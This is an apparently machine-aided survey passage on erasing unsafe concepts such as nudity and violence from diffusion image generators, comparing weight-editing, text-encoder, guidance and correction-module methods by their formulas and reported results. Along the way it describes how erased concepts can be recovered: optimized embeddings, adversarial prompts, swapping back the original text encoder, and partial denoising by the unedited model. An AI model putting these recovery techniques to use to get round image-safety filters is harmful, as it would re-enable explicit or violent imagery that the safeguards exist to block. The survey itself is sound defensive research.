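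RECE applies the same idea to UCE's formula. After editing the cross-attention matrices once, it calculates an embedding that still produces the concept, edits the matrices for that embedding too, and repeats. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs RECE for three such rounds. RECE remains fast because it calculates both steps directly, without retraining the generator.

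### Double projections: a stricter preservation rule

UCE balances preservation against erasure. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) instead makes preservation a condition that the edit must meet. On Stable Diffusion, its method changes the same key and value matrices as UCE.

The first projection chooses the replacement. The developer supplies embeddings of safe concepts as the columns of a matrix $S$, and the method keeps only the part of the target concept $c$ that these can express:

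$$c^* = S(S^TS)^{+}S^Tc$$

The plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse, which works even if some safe concepts are redundant. A replacement close to the original concept requires a smaller change to the weights.

The second projection restricts that change, $\Delta W$. With the preserved embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C_{\text{pres}}$, the condition is $\Delta W\,C_{\text{pres}} = 0$, which means that the edit has no effect on any of them. The solution is

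$$\Delta W = \frac{W_0(c^* - c)\,x^T}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}\,U^T, \qquad x = U^Tc$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, the columns of $U$ are the directions perpendicular to all the preserved embeddings, and $x$ is the part of the target concept along those directions. The edited matrix then gives the erased concept exactly the output of its replacement.

In the example above, this rule would prevent any edit if both A and B were on the list, because together they cover every direction and $x$ would be zero. Strict preservation can therefore make erasure impossible. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues keep only the most important directions, which allows small changes to the preserved concepts. They also recommend listing mainly related concepts, citing earlier evidence that erasing a concept mostly affects its close neighbors.

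Preservation was not perfect in practice. Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds information about each word's position and mixes in information from other words, so an embedding in a real prompt differs from the one on the list. Even so, the method did better than UCE on ten objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier still recognized the erased object in 0.8% of images, compared with 7.8% for UCE, and accuracy on the other objects fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. The edit took 7.4 seconds, about the same as UCE, while ESD took 11.2 minutes.

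### Editing only the text encoder

Like AdvUnlearn, two recent methods change the text encoder, but they avoid its compute-intensive search for attack prompts. Their developers cite research that found visual attributes concentrated in a few parts of the text encoder but spread across the U-Net's layers. Editing the encoder should therefore be less likely to affect unrelated concepts.

Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, presented DES at NeurIPS 2025. For each unsafe prompt, DES finds the harmless prompt whose embedding is least similar. It then subtracts the direction of the word "nudity" to obtain a target:

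$$t_i = s_i^* - \alpha\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

where $s_i^*$ is the embedding of the harmless prompt, $n$ that of "nudity" and $\alpha$ the amount to subtract. Training combines three losses. One moves unsafe prompts toward their targets, another keeps harmless prompts near their original embeddings, and the last gives the word "nudity" the embedding of an empty prompt, so that an attacker can't extract its meaning and combine it with other words. Ahn and Jung used 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and needed 90 seconds of training.

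Because DES chooses a dissimilar target, the resulting picture may have little to do with the rest of the request. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs each explicit prompt with one that changes only the unwanted part, such as "A topless woman in garden" with "a woman in summer dress in garden". A second network, the discriminator, learns to identify which kind of prompt an embedding came from, while the text encoder learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. A further loss keeps the harmless prompts' embeddings close to the originals. Training on 250 pairs took five seconds.

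The developers justify this with a mathematical bound:

$$R_c \le R_{\neg c} + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}}$$

$R_c$ is the probability that a prompt for the concept produces it, $R_{\neg c}$ is the same probability for harmless prompts, and $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ measures how well a classifier can separate the two sets of embeddings. If no classifier can separate them, prompts for the concept are no more likely to produce it than harmless ones. But the bound applies only to the kinds of prompts it was measured on, and an attacker can write a different kind.

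Both methods leave the part that draws the picture unchanged, so someone with the files could replace the edited text encoder with the original without retraining anything.

### Avoiding a concept or removing it

An edited model that no longer draws a concept on request may still be able to draw it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) describe two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model keeps its underlying knowledge of it. In destruction-based removal, the model itself becomes unlikely to produce pictures of the concept, whatever the input.

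Avoidance should therefore cause few side effects but leave the concept easy to recover with an unusual input. Removal should resist recovery but damage nearby concepts, since these share features with the erased one. After removal, the prompt still steers the image toward the missing concept, so the model should draw a similar concept in its place. After avoidance, the replacements should vary more.

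Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. Two of the methods aim directly at removing the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at the concept, while the task vector method trains it to get better and then applies the opposite change to the weights. In one test, a program searched for a new text embedding that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model performed the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept and how accurately it recognized unrelated ones.

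| Method | Recovered with a new embedding | Recovered from a partly denoised image | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

The results fit the predictions well. UCE and both versions of ESD behaved like avoidance, while gradient ascent and the task vector method behaved like removal. Gradient ascent and the task vector method also tended to settle on one replacement for the erased concept, whereas ESD's replacements varied.

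A low recovery rate doesn't prove that a concept was removed, however. Gradient ascent also did badly on unrelated concepts, so its low recovery rate may partly reflect a model that had become worse at generating images in general. Some methods also do well in one test but not in another. When the original model performed 10 steps instead of 5, STEREO's recovery rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. A model edited with the task vector method resisted new embeddings but could still fill in a recognizable *Starry Night* when the researchers masked part of the painting. These two results are ambiguous too, because a half-finished image or the visible part of a painting gives the model information about the rest.

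Lu and colleagues did not test double projections or any method that edits the text encoder. DES, TEA and AdvUnlearn are avoidance methods by design, since they leave the U-Net or transformer unchanged. The theory predicts AdvUnlearn's weakness against learned embeddings. It also predicts that concepts erased with double projections are easy to recover, because the method only redirects the outputs for particular text embeddings.

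### Moving to transformer generators

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use transformers instead of the U-Nets in older models. They also use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (how the noisy image should change at each moment) instead of the noise. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) therefore calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3. The developers of double projections left ESD out of their Flux tests for a similar reason.

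That is true of ESD's original code, but the idea can be adapted. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's loss that uses velocity predictions and adds a term to reduce attention to the concept's tokens. However, a developer has to redesign the method for the new model.

Methods based on a formula are easier to transfer because they need only a suitable matrix. Kumar and colleagues think UCE can be applied to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. MACE extends UCE to as many as 100 concepts with small trained add-ons, but Kumar and colleagues rule it out for autoregressive generators because it depends on the diffusion process.

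UCE can be applied to Flux, but it doesn't erase every object reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested both UCE and double projections on Flux by editing the text embedding layers instead of the attention layers, which also avoided the problem with word positions. UCE erased five of the ten objects completely, but the classifier still recognized the golf ball in 76% of images, the gas pump in 73% and the church in 63%. Across all ten objects, the average was 23.9%, about three times UCE's average on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With double projections, the average was 1.0%. The paper's text mistakenly gives 23.9% as UCE's damage to other objects, but its table gives 2.2 percentage points.

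Text encoder methods can be applied to newer generators too, but the results depend on who tested them. Ahn and Jung trained each of Flux's text encoders separately and reported that 9.47% of attacks succeeded against DES. Farashah and colleagues compared DES with their own method on two generations of Stable Diffusion, using three sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

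| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 92.58% | 42.79% |
| DES | 1.18% | 24.86% |
| TEA | 1.14% | 7.49% |

DES and TEA performed about equally well on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, DES prevented less than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and TEA about four-fifths, although TEA reduced image quality more. The comparison comes from TEA's developers, who had more reason to tune their own method than to tune DES. Even TEA did worse on 3.5 than on 1.4, although fewer attacks succeeded on 3.5 before erasure. Farashah and colleagues left out most of the other training-based methods because they did not apply to 3.5.

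Farashah and colleagues edited the text encoders for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the edited encoders, without further training, also reduced successful attacks on a version of Flux. A developer whose next model has a different text encoder has to repeat the edit and the tests.

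## Correcting a frozen generator while the image forms

A developer can change the picture without changing the generator's weights by altering the values it computes at each denoising step. Inference-time guidance does this using the generator's own predictions, while a correction module uses a separately trained network. Both methods should correct strongly when an unsafe picture is forming and not at all otherwise, so their success depends largely on how the program tells these cases apart.

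### Safe Latent Diffusion

Later developers still compare their methods with SLD, which dates from 2022. Its third noise prediction, alongside the two that classifier-free guidance uses, is for $c_S$, a fixed list of 20 unwanted terms that runs from "hate" to "cruelty". Schramowski and colleagues combine the three predictions as

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\right), \qquad \gamma = \mu\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right)$$

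Without $\gamma$, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The factor $\mu$ decides, separately for each number in the latent, whether to make a correction:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\left(1, \left|s_S\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S)\right)\right|\right) & \text{if } \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

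Here $\lambda$ is a threshold and $s_S$ a scale so large that $\mu$ usually reaches its cap of 1. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a cap.)

In the earlier example, the prediction at one position is 0.20 without text and 0.30 for the prompt, and ordinary guidance gives 0.95. If the prediction for the unwanted terms is 0.29 and $\lambda$ is 0.025, the two text predictions differ by 0.01, which is less than $\lambda$, so the correction applies in full. $\gamma$ is then 0.09, and the result falls to 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.09) = 0.275. If the prediction for the unwanted terms were 0.22, the difference would be 0.08, which is more than $\lambda$, and the result would stay at 0.95.

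SLD also has a warm-up period, which delays the correction so that the picture's composition can take shape. A momentum term adds part of a running average of earlier corrections, which strengthens the push where successive steps point the same way. Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | $s_S$ | $\lambda$ | Unsafe images on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | – | – | – | 39% |
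| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% |

For prompts that otherwise led to nudity, the medium setting tended to produce a bikini, and the stronger settings produced something closer to a dress. For the prompt "japanese body", the strong setting reduced the share of nude pictures from over 75% to 12%.

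At the maximum setting, the threshold is so high that the correction applies almost everywhere. The result often resembles that of a negative prompt, a common technique that uses the prediction for the unwanted terms in place of the prediction without text. Schramowski and colleagues write that negative prompts work less well than SLD, but the 18% rate for negative prompts is slightly better than SLD's at the medium setting.

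The developer has to choose one correction strength for all requests. *SafeGuide*, a paper from ICLR 2026, argues that any fixed strength will damage some harmless pictures and be too weak to correct some unsafe ones, because the risk varies between prompts and between denoising steps.

### Deciding from the prompt

A single list of terms also covers a broad concept unevenly. Violence, for example, includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which look quite different. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, published in March, represent each concept by several prototypes, which they build as follows:

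1. They write 400 prompts that contain the concept and, for each, a counterpart that leaves it out but keeps everything else.
2. They generate four pictures from every prompt, with the same random seeds for both members of a pair.
3. They convert the pictures into CLIP vectors and subtract those without the concept from those with it.
4. They group the differences into clusters and take the center of each cluster as a prototype.
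5. For each prototype, a program searches for a sequence of artificial token vectors whose CLIP text embedding points in the same direction. Stable Diffusion can then use the prototype like a prompt.

When a request arrives, the program compares the prompt's embedding with all the prototypes and picks the closest. If the similarity is below a threshold, it generates the picture without any correction. Otherwise it subtracts the prototype's influence at each step:

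$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \hat{\epsilon} - \beta\,d_p, \qquad d_p = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the prediction that ordinary guidance would use, $p$ is the chosen prototype, $d_p$ is its effect on the prediction, and $\beta$ is the strength of the correction.

A prompt below the threshold therefore produces the same picture as the unprotected model would, which SLD can't guarantee. But the program checks only the prompt, and only once, so a harmful picture gets no correction if its prompt isn't close enough to a prototype. Even so, on I2P, whose prompts are mostly harmless in their wording, the share of pictures that the Q16 classifier flagged fell from 35.6% to 5.2%.

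### Deciding from the forming picture

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeats the decision at each step. The developer first divides a concept into families, such as naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses. Each family has harmful keywords, example pictures, and safe keywords such as "clothed person".

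To decide when to intervene, the program measures whether the prompt $c$ and the harmful concept $h$ push the current picture in the same direction:

$$\text{CAS}_h(t) = \cos\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t),\ \epsilon_\theta(z_t, h) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right)$$

Once this score exceeds a threshold, the correction stays on for all remaining steps.

The program then uses the cross-attention layers to find where the harmful content is forming. For each family, it measures how strongly each position in the latent responds to the family's keywords and to its example pictures, and keeps the higher value as the score. It then assigns each position to the family that scores highest there. The pictures help when a prompt avoids obvious words, such as one that describes a drug deal as "a dark exchange in an alley".

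Finally, the program corrects the prediction $\hat{\epsilon}$ that ordinary guidance would use:

$$\hat{\epsilon}' = \hat{\epsilon} + s_h\sum_f M_f \odot \left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, w_f^{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, w_f^{\text{harm}})\right)$$

$M_f$ is the map of positions for family $f$, $w_f^{\text{safe}}$ and $w_f^{\text{harm}}$ are the averaged embeddings of its safe and harmful keywords, and $s_h$ is the strength. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the correction by the map at each position. SLD only pushes the picture away from unwanted content, whereas this formula also specifies its replacement.

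More precise guidance takes more computation. SLD adds one prediction per step, which increases the U-Net's computation by about half. Kil and colleagues' formula adds one prediction for detection and, once the correction is on, two more for every family.

Kil and colleagues report that their method outperforms every other training-free method they tested and also works on Stable Diffusion 3. They warn that NudeNet and Q16 often classify pictures that have collapsed into noise as safe, so a method can lower its measured rate of unsafe pictures by ruining them. For their own evaluation, they use a vision-language model that puts pictures that no longer match the request in a separate category.

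### Changing embeddings or activations

Some training-free methods don't work on the noise predictions directly. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from NeurIPS 2025, estimates the finished picture during denoising, scores its safety and adjusts the prompt's embedding accordingly.

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces activations, the intermediate values that a network computes from its input. It compares activations for pairs of prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one unrelated to it, and marks the activations that matter more for the concept. During generation, it overwrites the marked activations with average values from the unrelated prompts. NudeNet detected 6 exposed body parts on I2P, down from 665. FID improved slightly, from 17.00 to 16.65, but the CLIP score fell from 31.38 to 30.42.

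Comparisons between training-free methods are not very reliable. AdaVD, for example, removes a concept from the cross-attention values during generation. In Sun and colleagues' test, it left 582 of the 665 detections, and its FID of 163 suggests that the pictures had largely collapsed. But in Cai and colleagues' test, it reduced the share of unsafe pictures in the sexual category from 54.5% to 2.7%. At least one of the two teams probably ran it with unsuitable settings.

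### Receler: small erasers in a frozen model

A trained correction module can replace hand-written rules. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) attaches a small network, the eraser, after each cross-attention layer of a frozen U-Net and adds the eraser's output to the layer's. Together, the erasers have 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net.

Huang and colleagues train them with the same target as ESD, the weight-editing method, but only the erasers change. They add a penalty to confine the correction to the right part of the picture:

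$$L_{\text{Reg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\lVert o^l \odot (1 - M)\right\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $o^l$ the eraser's output at layer $l$, and $M$ a map that is 1 where the model pays strong attention to the concept's name and 0 elsewhere. Any output outside the marked region raises the penalty. Training also alternates between finding prompt vectors that bring the concept back and adjusting the erasers to resist them.

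An experiment with ten kinds of objects shows how much each part contributes. The table gives the share of pictures generated from paraphrased prompts in which a detector found the erased object, and the share of pictures in which it correctly found other objects.

| What the training changes | Additions | Erased object | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | – | 87.9% | 87.9% |
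| The whole model | None | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Erasers | None | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Erasers | Location penalty | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Erasers | Adversarial training | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Erasers | Both | 17.6% | 82.1% |

The second and third rows test architectural isolation fairly directly, because they use the same training target with and without changes to the original weights. Changing the weights lowered the score on other objects by 12.7 percentage points, and moving the training into separate erasers recovered only 2.2 points. The two additions recovered another 4.7. Freezing the generator therefore helped less than training the module well, and even the complete method still affected other objects somewhat.

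Huang and colleagues remove several concepts by averaging the outputs of separately trained erasers. A developer can choose which erasers to combine without retraining them, but averaging probably weakens each eraser's correction.

### SafePatch: a trainable copy of the encoder

SafePatch uses a larger module and a different kind of training. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-Control*, first presented it under that name in August 2025. Meng and colleagues published the revised paper in the Findings of ACL 2026. At each denoising step, the module adds a correction to the frozen model's prediction:

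$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_p) + S_\phi(z_t, t, c_p, s)$$

- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the frozen generator.
- $S_\phi$ is SafePatch, with its own weights $\phi$.
- $s$ is a safety instruction, such as "Add clothes to the person".

The module starts as a copy of the U-Net's encoder, the half that condenses the latent, so it can already recognize the content the generator produces. Meng and colleagues then train the copy on unsafe prompts paired with safe pictures while keeping the original frozen.

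The formula simplifies how the two networks work together. An encoder produces internal features rather than a noise prediction, and Meng and colleagues write that SafePatch injects its outputs into the base model. If these outputs enter the U-Net's decoder, as in the design that SafePatch imitates, the frozen decoder still has to turn the correction into a noise prediction. SafePatch would then have separate weights, but its correction would pass through the same layers where concepts overlap.

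### What zero initialization guarantees

SafePatch connects the copy to the frozen model through zero convolutions, a technique from ControlNet. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ControlNet to let users guide a picture with inputs such as sketches. A convolution multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds a constant. In a zero convolution, the weights and the constant start at zero, so the module has no effect on the generator at first.

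This guarantee ends with the first training update. A connection with a single weight $w$ turns an input $x$ into the output $wx$. At the start, $w$ is 0, so the output is 0. But the gradient with respect to $w$ depends on $x$ and the prediction error, which are generally not zero, so training can change $w$. If the update sets $w$ to 0.01, an input of 2 produces a correction of 0.02, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

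Zero initialization thus prevents the untrained copy from disturbing the generator with random output. It does not ensure that the trained module leaves harmless pictures unchanged, although Meng and colleagues conclude that the design preserves harmless behavior "at initialization and during training". They also train SafePatch on harmless pictures and captions to keep its output small in such cases, but this learned tendency can fail on unfamiliar prompts. SafePatch has no threshold below which the program switches it off.

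Classifier-free guidance could amplify even a small unwanted correction. The formula does not show whether SafePatch corrects both of the predictions that guidance uses or only the one for the prompt. If it corrects only that one, a guidance scale of 7.5 would turn an error of 0.02 into 0.15.

### Where the safety instruction comes from

The instruction specifies what SafePatch should change and, through a spatial map, where. The generator's frozen text encoder converts the instruction into vectors, and a cross-attention network produces the map by relating these vectors to positions in the noisy latent. For "Add clothes to the person", the map should highlight the person and not the bedroom around them. The map guides the correction but doesn't strictly confine it to the highlighted area.

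During training, each unsafe prompt comes with a suitable instruction. Meng and colleagues write that a language model produces these instructions from a template in an appendix, but the appendix only has directions for rewriting unsafe prompts as safe ones. The formula also requires an instruction during generation, and the paper does not explain who or what supplies it for a live request.

There are at least three possibilities, and they would lead to quite different systems:

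- The developer could use one fixed instruction for every request. This would be simple, but "Add clothes to the person" is no help with a violent picture and makes no sense for a landscape.
- A language model could write an instruction for each prompt. SafePatch would then depend on a prompt check like the ones in hosted services. The check would add time to every request and might see nothing to correct in a prompt such as "japanese body".
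- A classifier could choose from a list of instructions, including an empty one for harmless requests. Its mistakes would then become SafePatch's mistakes.

If a language model wrote the instructions for the test prompts, part of SafePatch's success in the experiments is due to that model. A developer who wants to reproduce the results needs to know how Meng and colleagues produced the instructions.

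### Safety results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

In Meng and colleagues' test on I2P, a version of SafePatch trained for several kinds of harm reduced the overall share of unsafe pictures from 27% to 7%. The table compares it with SLD and with two methods that fine-tune the generator, ESD and SafeGen. SafeGen targets sexually explicit pictures.

| Category | ESD | SLD | SafeGen | SafePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
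| Sexual | 10% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Self-harm | 20% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Hate | 18% | 10% | 13% | 12% |
| Violence | 26% | 14% | 13% | 8% |
| Shocking | 27% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Harassment | 18% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Illegal activity | 19% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| All categories | 20% | 12% | 11% | 7% |

SafePatch has the lowest overall rate, but its lead is smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction puts all the competing methods at around 20%, while the table lists SafeGen at 11% and SLD at 12%. SafePatch beats the best competitor by 4 percentage points, a small margin given how often Q16 flags harmless pictures.

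The comparison may also favor SafePatch in other ways. Meng and colleagues don't report which concept they used ESD to erase. The results suggest it was only nudity, because ESD more than halved unsafe pictures in the sexual category but reduced violent ones only from 32% to 26%. If so, most of the table tests ESD on content it wasn't meant to remove. SLD's rate depends heavily on its setting, which the table doesn't specify.

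The results are much closer for nudity, which all these methods can target. SafePatch removed 93.1% of the nudity from the "country body" pictures, compared with 91.7% for ESD and 91.3% for SafeGen. On the explicit prompts of NSFW-200, it scored 94.4%, below ESD's 97.2% and SafeGen's 98.6%. SafePatch therefore shows no clear safety advantage over weight editing for nudity in these tests. Its largest lead is in the violent and shocking categories.

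Other teams' I2P results for the same methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 make the ranking even less certain. Meng and colleagues found SLD safer than ESD. Huang and colleagues found them almost equal, with 33.7% for SLD and 32.8% for ESD, compared with 27.0% for Receler and 48.9% for the unprotected model. Cai and colleagues, using figures from another paper, list 35.6% for SLD and 12.2% for ESD. That SLD figure looks like an error, because six of the seven category rates behind it are below 23%. None of these comparisons includes an independent I2P result for SafePatch.

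### Results on other generators

Meng and colleagues also trained SafePatch for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, a larger model in the same family. They report these unsafe rates on I2P:

| Generator | Without SafePatch | With SafePatch |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14.82% | 1.54% |
| SDXL | 12.35% | 0.82% |

The reductions are large, but the starting rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 doesn't match the main experiment, where the same unprotected model produced 24% unsafe pictures on I2P. The paper does not explain the gap. The second test may have used only the sexual prompts, for which the main experiment gives 15%. The very low rate of 0.82% would also be easier to explain if NudeNet had judged the pictures without Q16. In that case, the results would show that SafePatch can reduce nudity on other generators but not that it can reduce violence or hate.

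The transferability that Meng and colleagues see in these results is limited to the method, because each generator needs its own module, trained on safe pictures from that generator. All three generators tested also have U-Nets. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 don't have the encoder half that SafePatch copies, so a developer would first have to decide which part of the transformer to use instead.

### What the module costs

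Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SafePatch adds parameters and computation and may be too slow for some uses, but they give no figures for its size, memory use or effect on generation time. A copy of half the U-Net is probably many times larger than Receler's erasers, and it has to run at every denoising step, even for harmless requests. By default, training took 25,000 iterations on two high-end consumer graphics cards. A developer has to repeat this training for every new generator, whereas SLD needs no training.

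## Building counterfactual training pairs

The training examples partly determine how narrow a correction is. Suppose a developer collects unsafe pictures that mostly show bedrooms in dim light and safe pictures that mostly show landscapes in daylight. A network trained to turn the unsafe pictures into the safe ones can reduce its error by removing the nudity, but also by brightening the light or removing the bed. Adding more pictures won't solve this, because averaging cancels only differences that vary at random, and here the bedrooms and dim light usually appear with the nudity.

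A counterfactual pair is two examples meant to differ only in the unsafe element. If both describe the same woman in the same bedroom and only her clothes differ, the network's training error increases when it changes the bedroom. But the network also learns any other difference that recurs across the pairs. If every safe version mentions a summer dress, the network learns to draw summer dresses as well as to cover people.

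### SafePatch's dataset

Meng and colleagues train SafePatch on what they call the aligned counterfactual safety dataset. They build it in four steps:

1. They collect unsafe prompts about violence, hate, sex and other subjects from the Lexica website.
2. A language model rewrites each prompt, changing only the phrases that violate the safety policy. It produces several versions and scores them for safety and closeness to the user's intent, and the best one becomes the safe prompt.
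3. The generator that SafePatch will protect draws several candidate pictures from the safe prompt. Another generator might have a different style, which SafePatch would then learn too.
4. The candidates go through three checks. Classifiers such as NudeNet discard unsafe pictures, and a vision-language model discards those that leave out something in the safe prompt. Human annotators then read the original unsafe prompt and decide whether the picture is an ideal safe version of it.

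For example, the safe version of "a bloodied soldier in a ruined church" might be "a soldier in a ruined church". The training item would then contain the original, unsafe prompt, an instruction such as "Remove the blood", and an image generated from the safe prompt.

The pairs are therefore aligned only in what the prompt mentions. Nobody compares the safe picture with the one the unsafe prompt would have produced, so the soldier's face, his pose and the camera angle can all differ. One advantage is that a developer doesn't have to produce unsafe pictures.

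Two features of the dataset could make SafePatch's test results look better than they should. The prompts in the I2P test set also come from Lexica, and Meng and colleagues don't mention removing them from the training data. NudeNet helps both to select the training pictures and to judge the results, so a kind of nudity that it overlooks could go undetected at both stages. The paper doesn't report rejection rates for the three checks or how often the annotators agreed, so the quality of the matching is hard to judge.

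### What the loss teaches

During training, a program adds random noise to the safe picture. The frozen generator predicts this noise from the unsafe prompt, and SafePatch learns to supply the difference:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_u) - S_\phi(z_t, t, c_u, s)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the safe picture and $c_u$ is the encoded unsafe prompt. As before, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the frozen generator, $S_\phi$ is SafePatch and $s$ is the safety instruction.

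Meng and colleagues claim that, because the pairs are strictly aligned, the remaining error comes "exclusively" from safety-related factors. A single number in the latent is enough to test this. Suppose the true noise is 0.50, and the generator predicts 0.80 under the unsafe prompt and 0.55 under the safe one. SafePatch then has to learn 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30. With $c_s$ for the safe prompt, this correction has two parts:

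$$\underbrace{\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(c_u)}_{-0.30} = \underbrace{\epsilon_\theta(c_s) - \epsilon_\theta(c_u)}_{-0.25} + \underbrace{\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(c_s)}_{-0.05}$$

Changing the prompt accounts for −0.25. The other −0.05 is prediction error that the generator would make even with the safe prompt. Much of this error is random and averages out over many training steps, but any systematic part remains. For instance, if the annotators tend to approve pictures with simple compositions, SafePatch can learn to simplify compositions.

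Even the −0.25 may not be entirely about safety, because a rewritten prompt may change more than the unsafe element. The claim is therefore too strong, although the paper doesn't measure how much this matters. A developer could remove the ordinary error by replacing the true noise with the generator's prediction for the safe prompt, and SafePatch would then learn −0.25.

The harmless examples have a similar problem. Meng and colleagues add captioned photographs from Flickr30k, a public collection, to keep SafePatch "silent" when a prompt is harmless. They give no separate loss for these examples. If they use the same loss as for the other examples, then when the true noise is 0.50 and the generator predicts 0.55, SafePatch's target is −0.05 instead of zero. SafePatch could then learn to correct the generator's systematic errors on photographs, which would change harmless pictures and might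 improve them. AdvUnlearn more directly penalizes changed predictions for harmless prompts, and the equivalent for SafePatch would be to penalize any output for a harmless prompt.

### More pairs or better pairs

Meng and colleagues trained SafePatch on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, it needed 50,000 iterations to come close to its best performance, and with 10,000 pairs it needed 25,000. The larger sets also gave better final protection. Most of the improvement came in the first 10,000 iterations, whatever the size of the set.

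This experiment shows that more pairs help, probably because they cover more kinds of unsafe content. It doesn't show that strict matching helps, because all three sets went through the same checks and the paper has no comparison with loosely matched pairs. Researchers could easily create such pairs by shuffling the safe pictures within each category, so that the prompt about the soldier in the church comes with a safe picture of, say, a street protest. If SafePatch trained on the shuffled set preserved harmless pictures just as well, the rewriting and manual checking would have brought no benefit in that respect.

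### Matched images for weight editing

Pairs can also train a method that edits the generator's weights. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, describe such a method, called PAIR. Its pairs are actual matched images. For nudity, Kim and colleagues made them as follows:

1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 1,100 pictures from prompts that named the concept.
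2. ImageGuard, a classifier based on a vision-language model, found no nudity in 27 of them, which they discarded.
3. RealEdit, an image-editing model, put clothes on the people and kept the rest of each picture as it was.
4. They kept the 1,000 pairs with the highest structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares two images position by position.

This took 83 minutes on one graphics card, and the erasure took another 24. The training target resembles that of ESD, but the safe half of the pair takes the place of the empty prompt:

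$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_u) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_s, x_s) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_u, x_u) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_s, x_s)\right]$$

Here $x_u$ and $x_s$ are numerical forms of the unsafe and safe pictures, $\theta^*$ is the original weights, and $z_t$ is a noisy version of the unsafe picture. An add-on called IP-Adapter lets the original model accept pictures as well as text. A second phase of training uses only text, since that is what users will type.

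If the original model predicts 0.80 for the unsafe half and 0.55 for the safe half, the target with $\eta = 1$ is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. The true noise doesn't appear in the formula, so the model doesn't learn the ordinary prediction error that affects SafePatch. But the target overshoots the safe prediction. With $\eta = 7$, the strength that Kim and colleagues use, it is 0.55 − 7 × 0.25 = −1.20.

The pairs also help to decide which weights to change. PAIR trains a small adapter for each cross-attention matrix, amounting to 0.05% of the model's parameters:

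$$W' = m\,\frac{W_0 + BA}{\lVert W_0 + BA\rVert_c}$$

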